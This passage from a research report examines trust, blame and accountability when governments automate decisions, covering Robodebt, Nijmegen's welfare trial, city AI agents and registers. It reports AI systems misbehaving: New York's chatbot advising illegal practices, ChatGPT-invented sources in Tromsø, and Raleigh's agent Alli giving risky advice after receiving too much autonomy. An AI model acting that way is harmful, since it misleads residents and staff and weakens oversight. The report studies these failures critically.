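- a cause: your income was €1,700, because we counted a deposit of €900 on 3 May
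- a counterfactual, meaning what would have changed the result: you would have kept your benefit if your income had been €501 lower

Participants in the experiment thought automated decisions were less fair overall than human ones. Individual reasons, given in two forms alongside the general rule, made both seem fairer than the general rule alone or no reason did. They improved the perceived fairness of automated decisions more, which narrowed the gap with human decisions and in some cases practically closed it.

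Henning and Langenbach measured fairness rather than trust, but they describe two experiments that are more directly about trust. Grimmelikhuijsen found that explaining the cause of an automated decision can make the system seem more trustworthy than giving no explanation. Warren and colleagues found that counterfactual explanations produced more trust than causal ones in decisions about legal driving limits.

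For someone in Anna's position, the cause is more useful than the counterfactual. From the cause, she learns that the city counted the deposit, so she can show that it was a loan from her brother. From the counterfactual, she learns how far she was over the limit but not where the mistake is. The counterfactual would be more helpful if the decision were correct and she wanted to know what to change. Likewise, if Robodebt's letters had clearly explained the averaging, the warehouse worker in the earlier example could have seen at once what was wrong.

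An agency's stated reason may expose a faulty decision to someone who knows the facts but make it look fair to someone who doesn't. Participants in the German experiment were judging ordinary decisions about strangers and could not check the facts. An agency that gives fluent reasons for wrong decisions might gain trust it does not deserve, at least until someone compares its letters with the records. Experiments by Lima and colleagues showed that giving reasons does not necessarily reduce blame after a failure.

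### What happened when a city trusted its benefit recipients

Robodebt and the Dutch tax authority treated people as suspects who had to prove their honesty. A randomised trial in the Dutch city of Nijmegen tried the opposite with ordinary welfare recipients. It began in December 2017 with 339 volunteers, whom the city divided into three groups. The first no longer had to look for work or accept any job on offer. The second had to attend group coaching but could set their own goals. The third stayed under the usual rules, with job-search duties and fines.

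The researchers asked people to rate their trust in the municipality from 1 to 4, once before the trial and again about a year later. The table covers the 248 people who answered both times.

| Group | Trust in the municipality before | Trust after about a year |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt from job-search duties | 2.98 | 3.12 |
| Coached towards their own goals | 3.11 | 3.26 |
| Usual rules | 2.92 | 2.91 |

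After adjustment for starting levels and personal background, the exempt group gained 0.21 points more than the group under the usual rules, and the coached group gained 0.26 more. Both differences were statistically significant and were roughly a third of a standard deviation. There was no significant overall effect on trust in national politics or in other people. As in the Selmayr affair, people changed their opinion mainly of the institution they held responsible.

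Greater satisfaction with the rules, such as finding them less of a burden, explained part of the exempt group's gain. Whether people thought the rules helped them find work or take part in society did not explain it. This fits the idea that people care about how an authority treats them as well as what they get from it. The reason for the coached group's gain is less clear, but they may have appreciated the city investing time in them.

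Money may have contributed too, because both experimental groups could keep more of their earnings from part-time work. The researchers also left out the survey at the end of the second year, when participants knew that the old duties and fines were about to return. More than half of the exempt group were worried about this. It is therefore unclear how long the gain would have lasted, or whether people would have felt betrayed when it ended.

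The trial is the best available evidence that a public body can raise trust by changing how it treats people, but it did not test whether this restores trust after a scandal. Its participants were volunteers, and the city did not select them because of any earlier injustice. Someone who has spent years fighting a false debt may need far more than friendlier rules before trusting the same office again.

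### Apology, compensation and delay

Victims' words and choices are the main evidence on whether redress restores their trust. They suggest that money matters but does not repair every injury. Objectors to the first Robodebt settlement described shame that interest payments could not undo. To correct that, the government had to say publicly that they had owed nothing and that it was at fault for accusing them.

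An apology is less convincing while the state is still fighting the people it has wronged. When Scott Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised in Parliament in June 2020 for any hurt or harm, the government was still contesting some of the refunds in court. The rules for redress can also create new grievances, as the petition by Jarrad Madgwick's mother showed.

Many Dutch parents seem to want someone to listen to them. Most of those claiming additional damages choose the slower route, which begins with their story. This is stronger evidence than a survey answer because they accept a longer wait. It doesn't prove that they value being heard most, since they may also expect a more generous settlement.

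Delay seems particularly damaging because it repeats part of the original experience. A parent who spent years waiting for the tax authority to answer a complaint must now wait for the state to calculate what it owes her. Parents and children were angry when the government postponed its promised review of the care files. Ordinary service users also connect delay with distrust. In the Australian survey, people whose trust had fallen often cited bad experiences, and one woman described three months without income while she waited for a decision on her claim.

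Governments face a choice between speed and accuracy when they compensate people. The Dutch flat payment put speed first, which disadvantaged the parents with the greatest losses. Carefully assessing each person's losses can make people feel respected, or it can make them feel they have to prove their honesty again. The effect probably depends on who does the assessing and how much evidence they ask for.

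The evidence is too limited to rank these remedies. The experiments on reasons and oversight involved people who had not been harmed by a system, and the Nijmegen trial involved no apology or compensation. Hood and colleagues measured newspaper criticism, but a drop in criticism does not prove that victims trust the government again. The national surveys in the Netherlands and Australia use new samples each time, so they cannot show whether any one person's trust has recovered.

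The Dutch recovery operation offers a chance to study what restores trust, because thousands of parents are still waiting for settlements and will receive them at different times. Researchers could ask them now how far they trust the tax authority, their municipality and the courts, then ask again after payment and a year later. Comparing parents paid early with similar parents still waiting would help separate the effect of the money from that of the delay. If the recovery organisation also chose at random which parents first received a personal apology from a senior official, the same survey could test whether the apology affected their trust.

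## What are cities handing to AI agents, and what has gone wrong so far?

Cities have mostly given AI agents low-stakes work, such as helping employees reset passwords and logging residents' reports of potholes. In the best-documented deployments, no agent decides benefits claims. The best-known AI failures in city government came from other kinds of systems: a chatbot, a risk score and text generators that staff used to write reports and summaries.

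### How an agent could handle a request for rent help

Suppose Leila emails her city at the end of February to ask for help with her rent. The city pays up to $1,500 to households with an income below $3,000 a month. She earns $1,700 a month and attaches her latest payslip and a letter from her landlord.

The city's agent is built around a language model, which can only produce text. Other software connects the model to tools, such as a search of the benefits register or a form for approving payments. When the model produces a request to use a tool, this software checks that the agent has permission, runs the tool and returns the result to the model. The model then produces its next request, based on everything it has received so far. The cycle repeats until the agent finishes the task or passes it to a person.

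| Step | What the agent does | Where a person may intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the request | Takes Leila's income and rent arrears from her email and attachments | Leila can correct a summary before the agent continues |
| Looks up records | Searches for her household and any earlier payments | A caseworker can confirm that the records are hers |
| Chooses actions | Compares her income with the limit, then selects approval, refusal or a request for more documents | A caseworker can take over if the rules require judgement |
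| Writes to a system | Records the decision and schedules any payment | The software can block the change until a caseworker approves it |
| Tells the resident | Sends a letter with the result and the reasons | A caseworker can read the letter first, and Leila can appeal afterwards |

Leila's payslip also shows her total pay since 1 January, which is $3,400. If the agent mistakes this for her monthly income, it will refuse her request. A caseworker who sees only "income $3,400, limit $3,000, refuse" will find nothing wrong. To catch the error, the caseworker has to open the payslip. This should preferably happen before the agent changes the register, because other offices may rely on that record.

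Small error rates also add up over several steps. If an agent gets each of five steps right 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, it completes about 90% of cases (0.98⁵) without a mistake. In a city with 10,000 requests a year, about 960 would contain at least one mistake. Some of those mistakes would be harmless, and a later step might reveal others.

### Agents for a city's own staff

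Raleigh, North Carolina, has some of the best-documented agents in city government, which serve city employees. According to Government Technology's *Raleigh, N.C., Turns AI Experiments Into Tech Strategy*, the city began with an internal chatbot in October 2025. Within an hour, an employee asked it how to change their name in the city's records. The chatbot also suggested updating their beneficiaries and requesting a new identification badge, which involved other departments.

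Raleigh then tested an agent called Alli from February to April 2026 and put it into service in May, according to *Raleigh moves AI agents into city services* (Andrews, 2026). Alli handles common IT requests from start to finish, such as adding someone to a mailing list. Another agent, Ral-E, answers questions and sends requests to the right team. By August the city had used the technology to resolve nearly half of its IT support requests without human help, and it was aiming for 85%. It plans to offer residents both agents, building on Ask Raleigh, the portal they use to request services and report problems.

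Some of the published figures for Raleigh are hard to reconcile. In March, before Alli went into service, Route Fifty's *Raleigh embraces AI to meet residents’ expectations* (2026) reported that only 2% of service requests needed human intervention. That figure probably measures something different from the "nearly half" resolved without help in August. It may refer to sorting requests, since the supplier, ServiceNow, claims that Ral-E sends 98% of them to the right place at the first attempt. Route Fifty also reports a 66% improvement in the speed of bringing in new employees, while ServiceNow reports a 66% reduction in service-desk costs. One of them may have attached the number to the wrong result.

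### Agents that residents use

Since March 2025, residents of Kyle, Texas, have been able to use AI agents on the city's app or website to report problems, ask questions and get updates. In StateTech's *Kyle, Texas, Uses AI to Expedite Citizen Service Delivery* (2025), assistant city manager Jesse Elizondo reported more than 12,000 requests, nearly 90% of them resolved at first contact. He also said the average time to resolve a request had fallen from 4.37 days to 2.41. Salesforce, which supplies the agents, makes similar claims.

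"Resolved" probably has two meanings in these figures. If the city had closed 90% of requests immediately, the other 10% would have had to take an average of 24 days for the overall average to be 2.41 days. More likely, "resolved at first contact" includes answering a question or logging a pothole that a crew still has to fill. The figures also don't show how often the system misclassified a request or sent it to the wrong department.

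Auckland, New Zealand, launched an assistant for residents around April 2026. It recognises details in photos, asks follow-up questions and creates a report about problems such as illegal dumping, graffiti or a missed bin collection. By 20 June, people had used it to report more than 4,000 problems, according to Auckland Council's *Council AI tool saves Aucklanders up to nine minutes per request* (2026). In early public testing, 80% of users found it easy to use, compared with 42% for the council's existing channels. The assistant carries out several steps, but it only starts a case. A wrong report could delay a bin collection, which is much less serious than a wrong refusal that could make Leila lose her home.

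There is less evidence of agents in European cities. Mayors of Europe's *Agentic AI for Trusted City Services* promotes TownHAL, a product that would put agents into municipal websites, but a promotional description doesn't show that any city uses it. In Britain, 95% of councils use or are exploring generative AI, according to a Local Government Association report cited in *Fault Lines* (Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues, 2026). That figure includes councils that only use a text generator to summarise meetings.

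### Pilots and the limits of counting them

Louisville, Kentucky, started a pilot in January 2026 that could bring AI closer to decisions about individual residents. The pilot's assistants use the city's codes, maps and permit records to help staff clear backlogs and give applicants faster feedback, according to Building Design+Construction's *Louisville, Ky., launches pilot project to streamline permitting and development with AI* (2026). PYMNTS's *Boston Tests If AI Agents Can Unlock City Data* reports that Boston has tested connecting agents to public datasets, which could let a resident ask what permits the city has issued for a property. An agent that only reads public data can mislead residents but cannot change their files.

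Cities' inventories rarely make this distinction clear. In its first AI report to the city council, Seattle IT, the city's technology department, counted 22 approved AI products in active use and 16 pilots. Eight of the pilots had finished, four were running, and the rest were about to begin, paused or under review. These totals cover all kinds of AI, so they don't show how many systems can change a record without approval.

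Forecasts have the same problem. The market research company IDC predicts that 65% of cities worldwide will deploy AI agents by 2027, Smart Cities Dive reports. Those agents could do anything from resetting passwords to stopping benefits, and the public would probably react very differently to mistakes in each task.

### The "Agentic City" and its promises

*The Agentic City* sets out a far more ambitious plan. It comes from Data-Smart City Solutions, a Harvard programme directed by Stephen Goldsmith, a former mayor of Indianapolis. Agents would help residents and staff with permits, send requests between departments and guide people through complicated procedures from beginning to end. They would free employees for work that needs their expertise, without replacing them. Residents would get better services, and city leaders would earn their trust.

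In an example from Goldsmith and his co-author Oliver Wise, excerpted in Briefly's *Local governments could deploy AI for good. Here's how*, a mother photographs a broken sidewalk near her child's school and sends the picture to the city. An agent classifies the problem, assigns it to a crew, tracks the work across departments and keeps her informed until the crew has finished. It also warns other people about similar dangers nearby.

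This would be an improvement on calling three departments, and most mistakes would be easy to notice because the sidewalk would still be broken. Leila's case is harder because she might never learn why the city refused her, and her caseworker might have no reason to reopen a file that looks complete.

The plan also depends on connecting departments' systems. Goldsmith, in *From Asphalt to Algorithms*, recommends shared standards under the city's control so that one agency can use the output of another's tool. Residents would not have to give the same information repeatedly, but an error could also spread between agencies. If the rent office's agent wrongly recorded Leila's income as $3,400, the childcare and transport offices might each refuse her a discount without asking for a payslip.

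Cities may not keep their promise not to replace workers if budgets are cut. In Jacksonville, Florida, the mayor's office and department directors have told employees to use AI to serve the public with "potentially fewer employees", according to the Jacksonville Daily Record's *City of Jacksonville incorporates AI into accounting, permitting and other services*. If a city removes the people who understand a service, it may have nobody left who can recognise an agent's mistakes. Chu (2026), in *Between Hype and Reality*, argues that a city's progress with AI is limited by the strength of its workers and operations. Raleigh's experience supports this, because the city spent more than a decade building its data and digital procedures before it introduced agents.

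Cities also have to decide how much staff time to spend checking an agent's work. In November 2026 two United Nations agencies issued guidance for cities on AI. Its central demand, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *UN smart city AI toolbox puts people in charge of public decisions* (2026), is that a person must remain responsible for verifying outputs, explaining decisions and correcting mistakes. If caseworkers check every payslip, the city loses much of the time an agent saves. If they check only refusals, they will protect people like Leila but miss payments to people who don't qualify. Checking only refusals may be a reasonable choice for a small rent payment, since a mistaken payment costs the city at most $1,500 and a mistaken refusal can lead to an eviction.

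### New York's chatbot stayed online for almost two years after its errors became public

New York's MyCity chatbot gave advice but did not act on anyone's case. Mayor Eric Adams's administration launched it in late 2023 to help business owners understand city rules. When two news organisations, The Markup and THE CITY, tested it in 2024, it advised businesses they could take part of their workers' tips and refuse cash, both of which are illegal. It also suggested that landlords could discriminate against tenants with federal housing vouchers.

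Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services, had warned on a panel about the Air Canada chatbot that government could not risk losing trust "even one time", as quoted in The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024). A co-founder of Nuvalence, a company that worked on the city's chatbot, described the department's attitude as "How do we get to yes?" and said they should work through concerns without letting them slow the project down.

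Adams defended the chatbot and promised to fix it. The city improved some answers, told users not to treat them as legal advice, and seems to have limited the questions the chatbot would answer. The warnings were honest, but they removed much of the reason to use the chatbot. A business owner who has to check every answer against the official rules might as well start with the rules, especially since New York's courts give little protection to people who rely on the city's mistakes.

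In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and blamed his predecessor for wasting about $500,000 on it. The city had taken it offline by 4 February, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). Mamdani was explaining a $12 billion budget gap at the time, of which the chatbot made up about 0.004%. It was a useful symbol because its mistakes were easy to understand and the person responsible had left office.

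The chatbot was also a small part of a larger problem. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* concluded that the technology office had managed the whole MyCity project and its contracts poorly, after spending $100 million. Learning to supervise suppliers takes an administration longer than removing a chatbot.

New York has continued to use AI elsewhere. Its service app, for example, can match a resident's photo to the right kind of request. In 2025 the city council passed a law creating an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to assess such tools and handle complaints. The city budgeted $1.4 million for six employees, and the office was due by June 2026, but there was still no sign of it in July, according to City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026).

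### Amsterdam stopped its welfare model after a trial

Amsterdam's Smart Check was a risk score for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. City staff began designing it in 2019, the year the national childcare-benefits scandal forced a junior minister to resign. They wanted to investigate fewer people and find more applications with serious errors. The fullest account is Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), based on several versions of the model that the city gave to journalists.

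The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and any earlier benefits, but not their gender, nationality or age. In a test in May 2022, it was still nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The developers had trained it on 3,400 past investigations, and patterns in other facts can reproduce a bias even when nationality is left out. They changed the weights of the training cases until the model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants equally often.

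The balance did not last in a 2023 pilot with nearly 1,600 real applications, where the model was more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch citizens. It also flagged more applicants than the city had intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding those who needed investigation. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, announced in November 2023 that he was stopping it. He later told the council that a model with "enormous bias" would have been very difficult to justify.

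Staff remained in control throughout the pilot. According to *Researchworthiness*, the Municipality of Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch government's algorithm register, one employee checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, another investigated it and a third made the decision. The entry lists the model as out of use but still describes it as better than staff at judging which applications to investigate. The pilot's results contradicted this, so the entry will mislead residents who rely on the register about why the city abandoned the model.

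Critics objected to the city's decision to try the model, not to the actions of a particular caseworker or supplier. In March 2022, an advisory council that included benefit recipients had asked the city to stop. The council called the model disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, the pilot would have scored nearly 1,600 people to find about 48. The city estimated it had spent €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

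Ending the pilot protected applicants from the model but returned them to caseworkers, who the city's analysis had found were also more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch citizens. By mid-2025, the city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias. Still, Amsterdam tested the model on real cases, published enough information for outsiders to check it, and stopped when the results were poor. The national tax authority had done none of this with its childcare-benefits model.

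### Text generators: a school report and a care assessment

In February 2025 the Norwegian municipality of Tromsø proposed closing eight schools. University staff preparing a response discovered that some of the research cited in the plan's background report did not exist. The municipality admitted that its staff had used ChatGPT, and it halted the public consultation.

PwC's *Evaluering av bruk av kunstig intelligens i Tromsø kommune* (2025), an evaluation that the municipality commissioned, attributed the errors to poor organisation. The municipality had not trained staff to use AI or told them which systems they could use. Authors checked their own work, and managers read the drafts too superficially to notice the false sources. PwC deliberately examined the organisation rather than individuals' conduct.

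PwC also concluded that the invented sources had not affected the proposal, because politicians had already decided in 2021 that they wanted fewer and larger schools. That decision explains why the plan closed schools, but not why it closed these eight. *Skolen min* (Giske, Skog and colleagues, 2026), an account by journalists at the local newspaper iTromsø, describes several hundred pages of ChatGPT logs in which the project leader told ChatGPT not to check the text and sources. The newspaper also reported that the municipality had asked ChatGPT which schools it could close. This does not prove that anyone followed the answer, but it makes the AI's influence harder to rule out.

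Senior managers took most of the formal responsibility. Kari Henriksen, the education director, gave up her post but stayed as an adviser. In a statement quoted in Digi.no's *Kommunetopp må gå av etter KI-skandale i Tromsø*, she said a leader has to take responsibility for errors in her area. Stig Tore Johnsen, the chief executive, also accepted responsibility, although there is no indication that he had used the AI himself, according to the AI Incident Database. By the time he left that autumn, he also faced a scandal over unlawful purchasing and new whistleblower complaints. The project leader drew intense media attention, but iTromsø chose to focus on his superiors and the municipality's procedures.

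The municipality withdrew the report. It had refused to release the ChatGPT logs, but after journalists appealed, the state's regional representative ruled that freedom-of-information law covers such logs. That ruling could matter even more for agents, because a log of the documents an agent read and the tools it used may be the only way to discover that it mistook Leila's total pay for her monthly income.

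A near miss in Britain could have harmed someone more directly. One of the 17 people Lyu and colleagues interviewed described a social worker who had used Microsoft Copilot to summarise an assessment. The summary contained "something completely different", and the interviewee said that if the social worker had not read it, the client might have received the wrong care plan. Nobody at West Midlands Police made a similar check when Copilot invented a football match. The interviewee's account is second-hand and does not mention anyone being blamed or any change in the council's rules.

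Under San Francisco's 2025 guidelines, employees are accountable for any material they use or share, however they produced it, according to the city's *Mayor Lurie Brings AI Technology to San Francisco Government*. The rule works if someone reads a draft before using it, as the social worker did. It is harder to apply to an agent that updates a file at night, because no employee has used or shared anything.

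### Has a city's AI agent harmed a resident?

Reporting on these deployments up to early December 2026 documents no case of an AI agent harming a resident. The closest example is a near miss in Raleigh that affected only employees. After Alli gained access to the city's records of past IT problems, it "started telling people to change registry settings", technology chief Mark Wittenburg told Smart Cities Dive. The registry holds basic settings for Windows, and a wrong change can stop a computer from working.

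Wittenburg said the advice was not wrong, but it was something the city would not normally ask employees to do. He said of the agent, Alli, that "we'd given her too much autonomy and too much information", and he blamed neither the supplier nor the employees. The city withdrew Alli, started again with less data and slowly expanded the agent's access. It also found inconsistencies in its own records that had contributed to Alli's mistakes.

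The absence of a documented case is weak evidence that agents are safe. Few agents are known to have the power to do residents serious harm, and people may not know that an agent handled their request. Councils may not be looking for such cases either. Lyu and colleagues heard that error rates rarely came up when British councils discussed AI, and found that councils gave little attention to complaints, appeals and near misses when they measured its effects. New York's office for handling complaints did not yet exist in July. Suppliers have much more reason to publicise the requests their agents resolve than the ones their agents get wrong. Raleigh's near miss became public when the official in charge described it in an interview.

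## What does the evidence predict when a city's AI agent harms residents?

Nobody has yet documented an AI agent in city government harming a resident, so predictions about public reaction have to rely on evidence from other kinds of failure. A hypothetical case makes those predictions specific enough to test.

A city pays housing aid to 40,000 households. It uses an agent that a supplier built on another company's language model. The agent reviews every case and recommends either continuing the aid or closing the file. It recommends closing 4,000 files, but 800 of those households still qualify. It therefore wrongly recommends closure in 2% of all cases, and 20% of its closure recommendations are wrong.

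Martin, a housing official, must approve each recommendation before it takes effect. He approves 400 files in an eight-hour day, or one every 72 seconds, and finishes in 100 working days. On an average day he approves eight wrongful closures. One of them is Rosa's, because the agent treated a one-off insurance payment as monthly income. The letter ending her aid has Martin's name at the bottom.

### Five predictions

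The confidence figures are rough judgements of how likely each prediction is to come true in a case like this one.

| Prediction | Confidence | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Residents blame the city more than the agent or either company | 70% | Residents who know the facts rate each party separately, and the city does not come first |
| They blame the city somewhat less because it bought the agent | 60% | In a large experiment, people blame a city equally for an agent it bought and one its staff built |
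| Martin gets more blame than his control over the outcome warrants | 65% | People who learn that he had 72 seconds a file blame him less than half as much as people who learn that he had ten minutes |
| Distrust spreads to the city's other AI services | 75% | A survey of the same residents before and after finds that trust in those services falls no more than trust in similar services run by people |
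| An inquiry faults individuals more readily for concealment than for what the agent did | 65% | An inquiry free to judge both criticises more people for designing, buying or approving the system than for hiding its faults |

The city has a duty to pay eligible households no matter what tools it uses, and people seem to care about that duty. Dutch respondents held public bodies no less responsible for discrimination by an algorithm than for discrimination by a person. Americans expected a hospital, more than its AI or the AI's developer, to make sure a decision was correct. However, Chinese respondents blamed the authorities less when AI made the error. None of these experiments involved a system that chose its own steps.

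The evidence is more mixed on whether using a supplier reduces blame of the government. Dutch respondents held a public body less responsible for an algorithm from outside than for one it had developed itself. An English experiment on street maintenance found that hiring a contractor did not reduce blame of politicians, but a larger replication elsewhere found that it did. Rosa would have to learn about the supplier before it could affect whom she blames, because her letter mentions only the city.

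Martin is easy to find and appears to have made the decision. In American experiments, people gave an employee more of the responsibility for an error when the employee worked with an AI rather than a human. Following an algorithm's advice did not protect a judge from blame. But inquiries into large failures have usually focused on people above front-line staff, so Martin's risk of blame is probably highest in the first weeks, before anyone publishes his workload. The public might be much more sympathetic to him if it heard about the 72 seconds.

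Distrust is likely to spread to the city's other automated services, such as its permit assistant, because people tend to generalise from one failed algorithm to others. The Selmayr affair in the EU mainly damaged trust in the institution at fault, so distrust would probably spread much less to services such as the city's swimming pools. The experiments on algorithms measured immediate reactions, so they don't show how long the distrust would last.

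The prediction about inquiries relies mainly on Robodebt. Australia's anti-corruption commission made findings against two officials, both for misleading other people, and against nobody for designing the income averaging. A body that looks for corruption can be expected to find dishonesty, but the Royal Commission, which had a broader remit, also criticised the same officials largely for misleading people or withholding information.

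Concealment is easier to prove than a bad design, because an investigator can compare what someone knew with what they told others. The difference is greater with an agent, because to fault someone for choosing it, an inquiry must show that they should have foreseen errors that nobody programmed. Suppose Martin's supervisor hears about wrongful closures in the third week and then tells the council that the agent is working well. That statement would probably damage her more than having recommended the agent.

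### How an agent differs from the older systems

Robodebt's software followed a rule that officials had chosen, whereas the housing agent chooses which documents to open and how to interpret them. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, by María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado, tested how such freedom affects blame. About 160 people in Britain and the United States read one of three versions of a story in which an AI hacks bank accounts, then rated from 0 to 100 how much blame the user and the AI each deserved.

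| Who chose what | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking accounts | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| The user told it to make money, and it chose hacking | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49.4 | 73.2 |

People blamed the AI more than the user once the AI chose the method, and letting it choose the goal too made almost no difference. This suggests that an agent's freedom will shift blame away from whoever gave it instructions. But the user ordered a crime in the first version and made an innocent request in the second, which would reduce the user's blame whatever the AI did. The user also owed the bank's customers nothing, whereas the city owes Rosa her aid. So the result better predicts blame for the employee who typed the agent's instructions than blame for the city.

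An agent's errors also vary. All the false debts from Robodebt's averaging had the same flaw, so critics could explain it once and discredit the whole scheme. The housing agent misreads Rosa's insurance payment, merges another tenant's file with a stranger's and misses the second page of someone else's lease. If one in ten households whose cases were wrongly closed complains, the city receives 80 complaints in 20 weeks, or four a week, and they may seem unrelated.

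The Dutch city described in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) could easily miss such a pattern. Its caseworkers use Avola, a fixed-rule program, to help decide who qualifies for welfare. The city's internal assessment gave no error rate because errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached". Each complaint goes to the caseworker who handled the case, and the researchers warn that the city may never analyse the complaints together.

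Varied errors would therefore protect the housing office from blame at first and let the harm continue longer. They could also make it harder for victims to sue as a group. In Michigan, a judge refused to let claimants represent everyone affected because each claim depended on individual details. The anger at Robodebt and the Dutch all-or-nothing rule may be a poor guide here, because in each case people were reacting to a single harsh rule they could recognise as unjust.

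When several companies share the work, it is harder to find who caused an error. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) uses "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which an organisation cannot see the rest of its supply chain. The model company may not know that anyone uses its model to review housing aid. The city may not know how the supplier tested the agent, or that the model company has updated the model. Providers' contracts also commonly disclaim liability for what happens when customers use their services.

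Using an AI agent probably weakens blame for the city a little, but people may disagree about who else to blame. When Carro and Lagnado divided an AI into a language model and a component that acted on its output, participants judged the acting component to be more of a cause than the model. By analogy, residents might blame the company that supplied the agent more than the company that made the model, though the experiment did not present the components as separate firms.

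The law may divide fault more precisely than the public does. Nguyen and colleagues note that Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions divides fault between developers and the organisations that use their systems according to how responsible each was. But the rule applies to claims under the state's discrimination law, so it would not cover an ordinary misreading of Rosa's insurance payment. A court would still need to find out what each company had done.

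If many cities use the same model, they may all have the same fault. Public bodies already share suppliers. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, found that Microsoft had supplied 46 of the 409 AI systems in Canada's federal register, more than any other outside company. A shared fault would probably spread distrust further than the older experiments suggest. Those experiments concerned algorithms with no known connection, whereas a city with the same agent cannot honestly say that its own is different. The city where the harm occurred might get less blame, since its leaders can point out that other cities had the same problem. Cities could also find a shared fault sooner if they compared complaints.

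The mayor's closeness to residents, however, pushes blame toward the mayor. Rosa can speak at a council meeting, and a local reporter can ask the mayor about her by name. If each of the 800 households has two voters and 150,000 people vote in the city election, the victims make up about 1% of voters. The original estimate of Dutch victims equaled only 0.25% of the national vote, so Prime Minister Rutte's re-election is weak evidence that a mayor would survive. Still, one failure doesn't reliably predict whether a mayor will keep office, and German respondents held a street-cleaning unit more responsible than the mayor above it.

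### Can logs make responsibility easier to trace?

Goldsmith argues for optimism in Vital City's *Government AI, the Road to More Bureaucratic Discretion and Accountability*. He wants inspectors and other front-line staff to use more judgement while AI keeps a clear record of who decided what and why. A supervisor could then notice that one inspector issues warnings at twice the rate of colleagues in similar neighbourhoods, or that fines depend on the business owner's race. *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (2025), a review of risk management for agents, likewise argues that detailed logs let an organisation determine responsibility after something goes wrong.

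In the housing case, a good log would provide more information than a paper form. Martin's signature on the form would suggest that he had considered Rosa's file, but the log would show that he had it open for 72 seconds and never looked at the insurance letter. If the log showed the same pattern in thousands of other files, it would also be evidence about the managers who set his workload. In Tromsø, ChatGPT logs revealed instructions that nobody could have found in the finished school report.

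But a log has to record the right things. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, set out five conditions for a sound investigation:

- investigators can recover each important action and its details
- they can see the context, including failed attempts and approvals
- they can check whether the action broke a rule
- they can follow the chain of people and software behind it
- they can trust that nobody has altered the record

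If the log records Martin's approval but not the documents he opened, nobody can use it to check whether he followed a rule that officials must read the evidence. Protecting records against tampering adds little delay. In tests by Nian and colleagues, a system that checked actions before they ran and kept tamper-evident records typically added 8.3 milliseconds. Yet only two of the approaches they surveyed protected records against tampering.

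A complete log can make it easier to find the mistake that caused the failure, but it may not be enough. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems and had experts label the component responsible and the decisive step. They then asked AI models to identify both. With full records, their main method identified the right component in 65.9% of runs and the right step in 30.3%. With only the components' outputs, those figures fell to about 54% and 17%.

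Methods for identifying what caused an AI system's failure are improving quickly. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports 72.3% accuracy in identifying the component responsible and 50.0% in identifying the step, on its own set of tests. But better software may not settle every case, because experts disagree too. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Kim and colleagues gave three experts the same complete logs, and the experts disagreed about which steps had caused the failure in up to about 60% of cases. Some disagreements arose because the experts had different ideas of how the agents should have approached the task. Experts might agree more about housing decisions, since housing rules define what a correct decision is.

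Investigators also have to decide what counts as the cause. If a later component should and could have caught an earlier mistake, Chen and colleagues assign the failure to it. This is a sensible way to find what to repair in software. If an inquiry applied the same rule to the housing office without considering Martin's workload, it would hold him responsible for all 800 wrongful closures. *AUDITA* (2026) criticises the search for a single culprit, because harm can have several sufficient causes or result from an omission, such as a supervisor never ordering a halt.

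Goldsmith's argument is therefore strongest inside the city's own offices, where logs can show what staff saw, how long they had and when they learned of a problem, and weaker for the supply chain. The city may have the approval records, but the agent's instructions may be with the supplier and the details of the latest model update with the model company. Unless the companies share this information, an investigator could have an excellent record of Martin's work and almost nothing about theirs. Goldsmith himself warns about poor data and managers who rubber-stamp an algorithm's suggestions, and he wants residents to have simple ways to challenge decisions.

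### What public AI registers leave out

Unlike a log, which records individual cases, a public register describes the AI systems a government uses. Registers might help Rosa find out who is responsible for the agent, but they seldom contain what she needs to contest its decision. Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, compared 8,368 records covering 72 countries. Every register they analysed named the system and the organisation responsible. Only the US federal register had a field for appeals, and only the US and Dutch registers had one for risks. The US register was also the least complete, with an average of 54.9% of its available fields filled in.

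Agencies can also reclassify a system so that they have less to report. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) traced 272 uses that agencies had classified in 2024 as affecting people's rights or safety. In 2025, 44 of them fell outside the new "high-impact" category, so the agencies no longer had to report their impact assessments, monitoring or appeals. For most of the 44, the agencies gave no reason or used a stock sentence.

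Agencies reported established operator training for fewer than one in five of the uses they classified as high-impact. In their entries, they often named someone who could correct an output but rarely explained how that person weighed it against other evidence. An entry for the housing agent could accurately list Martin as the human reviewer and omit his 72 seconds. An agency that leaves a field blank may still have training or an appeal process, but the public can't check.

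The Dutch city's register had similar gaps. It recorded that the city had assessed Avola's effects on privacy and fundamental rights, but left out the findings. An ombudsman's employee told de Troya and colleagues that the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power". The study had only eight participants, but they included the kind of specialists who would help someone like Rosa. Even they could not tell how complaints worked in practice.

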